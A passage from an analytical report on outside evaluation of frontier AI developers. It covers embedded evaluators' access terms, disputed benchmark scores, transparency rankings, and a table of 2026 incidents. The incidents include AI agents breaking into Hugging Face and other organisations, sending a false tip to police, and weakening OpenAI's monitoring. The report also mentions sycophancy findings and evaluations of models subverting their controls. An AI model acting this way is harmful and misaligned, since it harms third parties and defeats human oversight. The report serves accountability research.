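| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and separately assess its monitoring | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | Public findings, subject to redaction |
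| Transluce | Find gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI approves beforehand | Public findings, subject to redaction |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs by analysing models' internal workings | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some made public |

Alignment here means whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for good results.

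Apollo's terms are the most detailed, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes them at length. Six Apollo researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine four claims about "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine the controls on itself or its successors. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that models do not show it in demanding tests, that they have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

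OpenAI limits Apollo's access to agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarises a TechCrunch article. OpenAI can withhold information that is technically hard to provide, creates a security risk or would expose its intellectual property, but not information that is merely unfavourable. Apollo will be able to query checkpoints and read records of the model's reasoning and rewards during training. This mixture is unusual by Charnock and colleagues' standards, because Apollo gets much more information about training than most evaluators do but, as far as the reported terms show, only Level 1 use of the models.

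METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run and the access OpenAI agrees to. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The agreement on METR's second assessment, which covers monitoring, is still preliminary.

Goodfire may see more of how OpenAI's models work internally than any other evaluator, but the public may learn the least from its work. The main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A regulator shouldn't count Goodfire's work as an independent check on OpenAI's claims, even if it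 makes the models safer.

ITPro, Mother Jones and Mowshowitz describe the agreements but don't report who pays for any of the four assessments. METR said it took no money from OpenAI for its earlier investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to CNBC (2026), and it announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. An evaluator with that much money from other sources can more easily refuse bad terms.

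#### Whether any two check the same claim

The four tasks mostly cover different work. Apollo's and METR's overlap the most, since both could involve a model that tried to sabotage its own training. But METR will study one large training run, while Apollo will study models that OpenAI selects. They would check each other's work only if OpenAI gave Apollo that same run, which the announcement doesn't commit it to do.

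Other tasks cover related subjects but test different claims. Apollo will examine whether a model's reasoning would reveal subversion, while METR's second assessment will cover OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests, and Apollo will use test results for one of its four claims. If Transluce found that an important test was missing, readers would have reason to doubt an Apollo conclusion that relied on OpenAI's results, though they still wouldn't know what the missing test would have found.

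Dividing the work lets four small teams cover more subjects, but if Apollo misses something in its area, the others probably won't catch it. OpenAI also chose the evaluators and decided what each would cover, so it could leave a subject out without needing anyone to agree to ignore it.

### Whether this is employee-like access

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* sets out the main objections. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors' scope is very narrow and only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She added that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly.

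OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said OpenAI was giving them deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. The company also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

The critics are right that this falls short of what Altman promised. "Employee-like" access could never have meant access to everything, because many companies keep some projects from most of their own staff. But an employee can usually ask a colleague a question without first telling the company, and can follow a problem from one project into another. The lack of industry standards may explain why the four agreements differ, but OpenAI didn't need one to give evaluators what its chief executive had already offered.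 METR wrote in October that independent experiments would ideally come with the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions would have.

Mother Jones argues that the assessments aren't independent at all, because OpenAI decides so much of what the assessors investigate. It discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. The argument is too strong in the case of METR and Apollo, which can draw their own conclusions and publish unfavourable ones. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but says they don't meet the pledge.

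Anthropic started with a commercial firm, Accenture, whose staff will have employee-like access. CNBC reports that these staff come from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, and will test safeguards and assess whether models act in line with human values. Anthropic will pay for their work directly because, it said, the work was urgent and no settled system for funding independent evaluation existed. It added that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

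Anthropic was also talking to METR and other nonprofits, which planned to use their own money to pilot "elements" of embedded evaluation. If those talks succeed, a nonprofit with its own funding could work alongside a firm that Anthropic pays. This would be most useful if both examined some of the same claims, because a consistent difference between their reports might show that payment affects the results. Neither arrangement will help outsiders much unless the evaluators can publish, and Anthropic noted that there are no standards for how embedded evaluators should report their findings.

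### Talking to employees

Employees often know what an evaluator should ask for. For example, internal records may show that a monitoring system was running, while the engineer responsible knows that it covered only half of the activity. Von Arx said that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

Apollo may suggest people to interview, but OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak with freely. If anyone else approaches Apollo's researchers, the researchers must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This gives OpenAI a chance to protect secrets, but it also prevents employees from reporting problems privately through Apollo.

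The risk to such employees had become a public issue a few weeks earlier. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had also been the main technical contact for METR.

The three fired researchers say OpenAI punished them for raising safety concerns or working with outsiders. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying that the company told him, only verbally, that it was firing him over the way he communicated with METR. He said it gave no details, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply he had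 leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three warned that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns. In a statement carried by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it says an investigation found that the three researchers had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The statement also refers to a significant breach of trust beyond what their letter described. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company was no more specific. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that, according to The Wall Street Journal's sources, the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with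 an outside safety organisation. OpenAI told the newspaper that the misconduct went beyond that.

OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't settle the dispute. But the dismissals could discourage employees from talking to evaluators even if OpenAI's account is correct. Employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe. OpenAI's list of approved employees might help the people on it, since they can show they had permission to talk, but it gives everyone else another reason to stay silent.

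The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not cut METR off and included it among the four organisations in November, though with a narrower scope than METR wanted.

### What the public gets to read

An evaluator may need the developer's permission to publish the evidence for a finding. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions and their ability to judge them, and it will list the questions it couldn't assess.

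The rule against removing unfavourable findings may be hard to enforce, because the same passage can be both confidential and embarrassing. For instance, a record of a safeguard failing may also show how the safeguard works. In the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo names nobody outside the two organisations to decide whether a redaction is justified.

A stricter rule applies to employees' statements. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI skipped a safety test to meet a deadline. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from test records. Otherwise, Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to attest to the claim and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

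This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and readers from mistakes, since an engineer may misremember or know only some of the facts. It also lets OpenAI keep a true statement out of the report if no records support it. Readers who learn that the company refused an attestation can draw their own conclusions, though they may not know how serious the matter was. An attestation could be stronger evidence than an interview, because OpenAI would make the statement formally and could face consequences if it were false.

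#### Redactions that readers can't see

Apollo's right to discuss redactions matters because readers can be sceptical about missing evidence only if they know it exists. In Dye's model, silence protected managers because investors couldn't tell whether they had anything to disclose. When a redaction is visible, readers know that OpenAI is withholding something, even if they can't tell whether the reason is security or embarrassment.

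METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, had weaker terms when they tested embedded evaluation at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI accompanied the researchers on site and supplied their devices. It received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. The evaluators said they expected more openness in future evaluations.

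The two nonprofits described their access as deep, but someone reading only the summary couldn't tell whether the summary left out anything important, so good access doesn't guarantee good disclosure. Apollo's terms are better for disclosure, even though its access has many limits. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo considers it essential to be free to explain the conditions of its work, and that it still wants access equal to an employee's.

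METR used a different arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer, asked the developer to approve any non-public information for release, and then wrote the public report itself. The approval step gave developers strong control over the evidence, but covering several developers in one report may make it harder for any one of them to delay or shape the whole report.

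#### Delay

The summary of the METR and Redwood pilot came out on October 22, more than ten weeks after the work ended. The evaluators had assessed OpenAI's monitoring system as it existed on or before July 21, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Readers in October therefore had to rely on OpenAI for information about the current system.

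Some delay is useful because publishing a weakness before the developer fixes it could help attackers. An official who must decide whether to act doesn't need to wait as long as the public. Brundage and colleagues propose that every assessment should state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and should lapse when those conditions change.

Results from Apollo's full assessment could not have appeared by the end of 2026. Even if its researchers had started on the day of the announcement, their four months would have run until mid-March 2027.

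#### How developers report outside assessments

Developers may also describe an assessment in their own system cards, where they choose the wording. Brundage and colleagues found that this reporting is sparse and inconsistent. Many system cards omit details of the methods, and some mention outside evaluators only in general terms. Some don't name the evaluators, so readers can't ask them whether the developer's summary is fair.

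Several contributors to that paper work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would benefit from better access and clearer credit, but anyone can check this finding by reading the system cards. The finding covers practice only up to December 2025, so it doesn't include the embedded assessments, for which OpenAI has at least named the evaluators and outlined their tasks.

#### Whether a regulator sees the full report

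The reported terms of the four agreements cover what OpenAI and the public see, but they don't give a government body the unredacted reports. California's summary requirement doesn't do so either, though European officials may see more through the evaluators' reports that developers attach under the EU's Code.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that a company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, receive the full report, and that everyone else receive a redacted version. A regulator with both versions could check whether the company had made the redactions to protect secrets or to hide bad news. The regulator could also use evidence that shouldn't be public, such as details of an unfixed weakness.

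While outside assessment remains voluntary, a rule that regulators must receive full reports could lead a developer to agree to a narrower assessment, or to none, because it expects officials to read everything. The rule would therefore work better alongside minimum requirements for what evaluators can see.

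## Retesting and public criticism of developers' claims

Unlike embedded assessors, people who test a released model or read a published report don't work on the developer's terms. This section looks at whether developers change their own accounts after these people criticise them. Companies rarely explain why they corrected a figure or released a late report, so outsiders usually have to judge from the timing whether the criticism was the cause. The best evidence is a change that soon follows the criticism, matches what the critic found and wasn't already planned.

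### OpenAI's o3 and a maths test

FrontierMath is a test made up of unpublished, research-level maths problems, created and run by Epoch AI, a research institute. In December 2024, OpenAI presented o3, a model it had not yet released. Candid.Technology quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, as saying of o3's FrontierMath results that "in aggressive test-time compute settings, we're able to get over 25%". Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while it works on an answer. The next-best model had solved 2 percent of the problems.

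OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025. Two days later, Epoch published its own results, in which the released model solved only about 10 percent of the problems (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*).

Bad luck can't explain a gap that large. Epoch's private problem set, introduced in February 2025, has 290 problems, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). A model that could solve 25 percent of them would average about 73 correct answers and almost never get as few as 29.

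The two tests differed in several ways, however. *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (Gülen, 2025) reports that OpenAI said it had "tuned" the released model "for speed". Customers therefore weren't getting the model from the December demonstration, which probably also used more computing power. Suppose a model uses extra computing power to attempt each problem three times, with a 10 percent chance of success each time, and can recognise a right answer when it finds one. It would then solve about 27 percent of the problems (1 − 0.9³). Extra attempts help less on a real test, where some problems are easy and others are out of reach, but they could still account for much of the gap. The problems had changed too, since OpenAI can't have used a February 2025 set in December 2024.

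OpenAI's first statement may therefore have been accurate, and Chen did mention the unusual settings. But it was incomplete for anyone deciding whether to use or regulate the product, because OpenAI did not say how the released model would perform. Epoch supplied a figure for that model almost four months after the claim, but only two days after the model became available to test. OpenAI explained the difference and did not have to retract anything.

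OpenAI funded Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, so Epoch was not a hostile critic. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch says that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them and has access to them and their solutions, except for a holdout set. The public learned of the funding only when OpenAI presented o3. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had apparently told Epoch to keep the funding secret until then, and that an Epoch contractor complained online that the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about it.

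Within about a month of the o3 demonstration, Epoch acknowledged that it had not communicated clearly and described the arrangement. Public criticism clearly led to more disclosure in this case, but the disclosure came from the evaluator. Epoch had also kept the right to publish evaluations of any model, and three months later it used that right to publish a result that embarrassed its funder. The right to publish probably did more for the public than independent funding without that right would have done.

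Even a correct score can be hard to interpret. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that people who can't see the problems don't know whether a higher score means better reasoning or just that more of the problems turned out to be easy.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it said in its launch post that the model had reached the ceiling of ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9 percent. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and scores more for using fewer moves. The same day, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, published two scores for Astra, 99.9 percent and 62.7 percent, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

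Both scores are real. They differ because ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes a model information, carries out its moves and controls what it remembers. The Standard harness treats every company's model alike and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long.

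ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning effort it asked for.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. On this test, memory mattered more than extra thinking. The best adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, presumably because the model didn't have to work out the game again before each move.

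Officials comparing companies should use the 62.7 percent score, because other companies' models can be tested under the same conditions. The 99.9 percent score is more useful for judging what people could do with Astra, because other software developers can use the same features. If the test measured hacking instead of puzzles, the higher score would matter more for safety, since attackers don't have to use a neutral harness.

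OpenAI's launch claim was accurate but incomplete, and ARC Prize immediately supplied the missing score. It also said that it wasn't claiming Astra is artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person. OpenAI didn't need to withdraw its figure and didn't do so.

#### When the developer corrected the evaluator

Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had challenged ARC Prize's method after OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8 percent. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which OpenAI published on July 29, attributed the low score largely to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. On the public set of games, Sol scored 13.3 percent with the official harness and 38.3 percent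 when OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history.

ARC Prize's second harness in September used the same two features, and the foundation said it would report both scores from then on. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now explains the difference. ARC Prize didn't name OpenAI's complaint as the reason, but the matching features and the timing make it likely that the developer's criticism led to this more complete reporting.

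A regulator can't count on developers to correct safety tests in this way. OpenAI wanted to show that an outside test had made its model look too weak at puzzles. If a test made a model look too weak to help with a cyberattack, the developer would have much less reason to point out the mistake.

### Scores that changed on launch day

OpenAI also edited the Astra launch post after publishing it. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares copies of the post saved by the Internet Archive. In the table, "hallucination" means giving made-up answers, ExploitBench is a cybersecurity test, and Claude Fable 5.1 is an Anthropic model.

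| Published figure | First copy, 2:23 p.m. | About three hours later | The next evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath's hardest tier | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath's hardest tier | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's version of ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

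OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, software and run, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, said late revisions were common because all these details were still changing just before a launch. He wanted companies to state what had changed whenever they revised a score.

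Chance could explain the change in Astra's hallucination rate only if the test was small. With 200 questions, the two rates would mean about eight errors and four, a difference that two runs of the same model could easily produce. With 5,000 questions, they would mean 210 errors and 100, and chance would be a very poor explanation. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card didn't give the number of questions. Without that number, neither they nor a regulator could check OpenAI's explanation.

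Forlini's article appeared about 30 hours after the first archived copy. By then, OpenAI had restored the hallucination rates and was considering restoring Sol's ExploitBench score, because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. Her questions to the company about the post may have prompted some of these corrections, or OpenAI's staff may have found the errors themselves. The archive made the changes visible in either case, and a regulator could get the same benefit by requiring developers to keep every published version of a system card.

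One change in a reported score may just reflect OpenAI's choice of its best result. A draft sent to journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6 percent, while the published post gave it as above 99.9 percent. ARC Prize's table lists 98.6 percent at maximum effort and 99.9 percent at high effort. OpenAI states in the post that it reports the highest score at any effort level, so it disclosed the selection, which raised this score by little more than a point.

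### How competition for attention produced errors

Journalists and commentators compete to publish early and to be read, and the coverage of Astra contains mistakes that this competition encourages. At launch, the technology site TNW (2026) compared Astra's score of 99.9 percent with its predecessor's 7.8 percent, although Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter harness and its predecessor's from the Standard one. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, a rise of 55 points instead of 92. The information needed to avoid the mistake was public, since Willison reported both of Astra's scores, with their harnesses, in his write-up of the launch.

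TNW admitted the error in a later article, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, and said that many others had made the same comparison. But the new article overstated the case in the other direction by saying that OpenAI's edits to its launch post ran "mostly one way", in Astra's favour. That was fair for some hours on launch day, but by the time Forlini's article came out, OpenAI had reversed several of the changes that flattered Astra most.

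Of the edits Forlini listed that still stood, two helped Astra and three made it look less impressive by comparison. OpenAI had cut Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score and raised Astra's coding score by 0.2 points, but it had also raised Sol's ExploitBench score and two Anthropic models' scores on a healthcare test. Readers of TNW's summary would have expected a much more lopsided record.

An outlet might accept such errors because publishing quickly can bring in more readers. Suppose a story gets 100,000 readers if it appears within the hour and 20,000 if it appears the next day after careful checking. If the quick version has a 30 percent chance of a serious mistake, publishing quickly still gains readers on average unless each mistake drives away more than about 267,000 readers in the long run (80,000 ÷ 0.3). Most corrections drive away far fewer. Outlets have the same incentive to prefer a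 dramatic contrast to a qualified one, whether the story praises a developer or accuses it.

Coverage by more outlets doesn't necessarily fix this, because many repeat the same figure from the same launch post. An official should check the test report or the archived page before relying on a commentator's summary. A developer's denial doesn't settle the matter either. Forlini recalls that Meta denied reports in 2025 that it had artificially boosted its Llama 4 scores, and that its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said the company had "fudged" them.

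### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, and both published their findings on August 27. Each company relaxed some safeguards around its models so the other could complete the tests. The companies mainly studied how the models tend to behave in difficult situations, not whether the models could help someone build a weapon.

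Anthropic reported that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as its own models or better overall. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were too willing to help with simulated misuse. It also found that every model it studied from either company, except o3, was sycophantic to some degree, tending to agree with users or flatter them when it shouldn't.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and reported that they were good at following a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting requests. They did less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. On questions that tempt a model to make up facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time, which reduced false answers but made the models less useful. OpenAI's reasoning models declined less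 often and gave more false answers.

Some of these results are more believable because they went against the tester's commercial interest. Anthropic reported that a rival's models behaved as well as its own, and OpenAI reported that its models made up more facts than Claude did. Each company's criticisms of the other's models need more caution, because each chose its own tests and may have developed them around weaknesses it had already fixed in its own models.

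Neither company was checking a particular claim, so there was no earlier statement to correct. The exchange added information about models that had been on sale for three months to more than a year, too late to affect their release. It did not cover OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5, which came out before the findings did.

The exercise was also cooperative. Each company knew the other was about to publish a report on its models, which may have made the reports fairer but also milder. A rival that bought ordinary access and tested without an agreement would be freer to criticise, although the developer's safeguards might block some of the tests and its terms of use might forbid them.

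### Late and disputed safety reports

#### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Outsiders can notice a missing safety report without testing anything. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google explained the delay by saying that the first release had been experimental. Transformer pointed out that until the card came out, outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

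Google had promised the Biden White House that it would publish reports on all significant new public releases. Some people argued that Google kept this promise, because the wording didn't require the report to appear on the same day as the model. Because the promise had no deadline, critics could object to the delay but couldn't show a clear breach.

Google published the model card after people complained, but it had already said it would publish one. The criticism may have led Google to publish it sooner, but there is little sign that it had any other effect. California's law has since required large developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model.

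#### GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the more serious allegation that OpenAI had broken SB 53, California's AI safety law, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had released the coding model on February 5. It was the first model the company treated as a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the safety policy that SB 53 obliges it to follow. On February 10, Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the group's claim that the release lacked safeguards the framework required, which were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

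The disagreement was mostly about how to read the framework. The Midas Project said that a high cybersecurity rating was enough to trigger the safeguards. OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only for a model with both this rating and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the model's system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

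OpenAI and The Midas Project also disagreed about the facts. OpenAI said that indirect tests and its experts' judgement showed no long-range autonomy, but it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Even if OpenAI read the framework correctly, its compliance depended on an ability that it couldn't measure directly.

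OpenAI didn't change its position. The clarification in the system card came before the allegation, so the Midas Project didn't prompt it. The group did get OpenAI to defend its reading publicly within days and to concede that the policy was unclear. Someone who read only the system card might not have realised that the framework could be read another way.

No official finding on the allegation is publicly known. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. The office was still setting up an AI accountability programme early in 2026, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. California did not sue OpenAI until November, after the Hugging Face attack.

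This kind of criticism is weaker without a ruling from an official or a court. Until one disagrees, OpenAI decides what its own framework means. Outsiders can quote the text, but they can't make OpenAI choose the stricter reading. Regulators could reduce such disputes by asking developers to state, before a release, exactly which test results trigger which safeguards.

The magazine also corrected the emphasis of Nolan's article on the day it appeared, changing the headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the allegation and moving the company's statement higher in the story. The case can be described either as an accusation that a company may have broken the law or as a disagreement about a policy's wording, but the accusation attracts more readers.

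### Grading developers year after year

The Foundation Model Transparency Index tries to measure whether developers as a group are becoming more open, which single disputes can't show. Researchers at Stanford and other universities give each company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it makes public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assigns 34 points to the resources that went into a model, such as data and computing, 30 to the model itself, including its risks, and 36 to how people use it and how the company responds to problems. The points reward disclosure, so a company can score well with a risky model if it describes the risks clearly.

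Only five points cover risks, and another five cover measures to reduce them. A company's total is therefore a poor measure of how well it reports the dangers that most concern frontier AI regulators. Companies earned 32 percent of the risk points on average. Anthropic and OpenAI each got 60 percent, Google and Meta each got 20 percent, and xAI got none.

The researchers have changed how they collect information, as well as which companies and indicators they use.

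| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who compiled the information | The researchers | The companies | 7 companies, and the researchers for the other 6 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 100, of which 9 were unchanged |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

#### Evidence that grading draws out information

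For the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers searched for public information and let companies dispute their scores. Rishi Bommasani, who led the index, said at its release that he hoped the comparison with competitors would motivate companies to become more transparent (Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*).

Seven months later, it seemed to have done so. For the 2024 edition, companies wrote reports covering every indicator, and each report included previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Some of this was easy to give, such as a statement that the company did not use human labour to create training data. Several companies also revealed for the first time how much computing they had used. Because the information appeared in reports written for the index, there is little doubt that the index prompted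 its release. This is much better evidence of an outsider's influence than the timing of Google's model card.

The scoring process still leads companies to disclose more. In 2025, the researchers sent each company its provisional scores, and companies corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of about 19 indicators. Final scores were 9.7 points higher than the provisional ones. The index also led some companies to describe how they protect their model weights from theft, and 8 of the 13 now do.

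Participation has fallen, however. Only 7 of the 23 companies the researchers contacted in 2025 submitted a report, down from 14 the year before. Of those that didn't, one said it was too busy, and another said it didn't consider itself an AI developer. Anthropic did not write a report but discussed its scores with the researchers at length. Reports written by companies scored about twice as high as those the researchers compiled, partly because only companies can release private information and partly because the less open ones tend not to take part.

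#### Why the fall in the average is hard to interpret

The average fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, but a large part of this comes from the choice of companies. The researchers added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, whose scores averaged about 21.5. Wan and colleagues give enough information to compare eight companies in both years, and the average for those eight fell only from 52.9 to 47.1. (They print two slightly different scores for Anthropic and for Meta. This calculation uses the ones that agree with their overall average.)

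The fall is larger for the companies that frontier AI regulators care about most. The average for Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI dropped from 49.6 to 38.4, with Meta losing 29 points and OpenAI 14. Gains by IBM and Writer, which mainly sell to businesses, partly offset this decline in the overall average.

The indicators also became stricter. A company used to get a point for any clear description of what its model could do, even one as broad as "text generation". Now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. A company that published the same documents in both years could therefore lose points. Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, 55 were new and 36 were altered. Stanford HAI also warns about the change in criteria.

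Some of the decline is real. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and it stopped describing which behaviours it permits and prohibits, which it had done for Llama 2. Both examples involve the same kind of information from the same company, so they are better evidence than the averages. A future edition could make the comparison easier by also scoring companies on the old indicators.

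The researchers scored one flagship model per company, so the scores can also miss disclosure failures on other models. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI got the point for testing risks before release and publishing the results at release. Google, scored on Gemini 2.5, did not. OpenAI got the point for o3, and its failure to publish a system card for GPT-4.1 didn't count against it.

#### What a ranking rewards

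All five frontier developers finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low position but gain little from a high one. IBM, which scored 95, advertises its models as trustworthy to business customers, who may want to know about a model's training data and risks before building on it. xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each, and neither wrote a report. Public criticism seems to work best on a company that has such business customers or would be embarrassed to come last.

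The 2025 edition was still the latest in October 2026, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). A separate Future of Life Institute index grades companies on safety. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that no company got better than a C+ in July 2026, and that the institute accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of weakening earlier safety commitments. The institute was already grading these companies during that period. A ranking puts little pressure on companies that relax their commitments together, because none of them falls behind the others.

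## Incidents first revealed by victims, journalists and investigators

Critics and compilers of rankings mostly rely on what a developer has published or on models that anyone can buy. When an AI agent breaks into another organisation's computers, it leaves evidence that the developer doesn't control and may not know about. Such break-ins happened repeatedly in 2026, often while developers were training or testing their models.

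The table gives the order in which people found out about the main cases. A dash marks something uncertain or absent.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | First public account | When a government knew | Later changes to the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 11–13 | By July 20 | Hugging Face, July 16 | — | OpenAI first saw mainly a security failure, later misaligned models |
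| Access to Australia's Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June | — | Public by September 23 | September | — |
| Breaches of three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | By July 30 | Anthropic, July 30 | — | Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September |
| Meta's case | — | By August | Meta, August | — | — |
| Google's case | — | — | The Wall Street Journal, then confirmed by Google | — | — |
| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | — | — | Public by October 12 | The police were the target | — |
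| Agents weakening OpenAI's own monitoring | — | By October 20 | OpenAI, October 20 | — | — |

### How the Hugging Face attack came out

The public first learned of the attack from its victim, Hugging Face, which announced on July 16 that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage, and said so publicly the next day.

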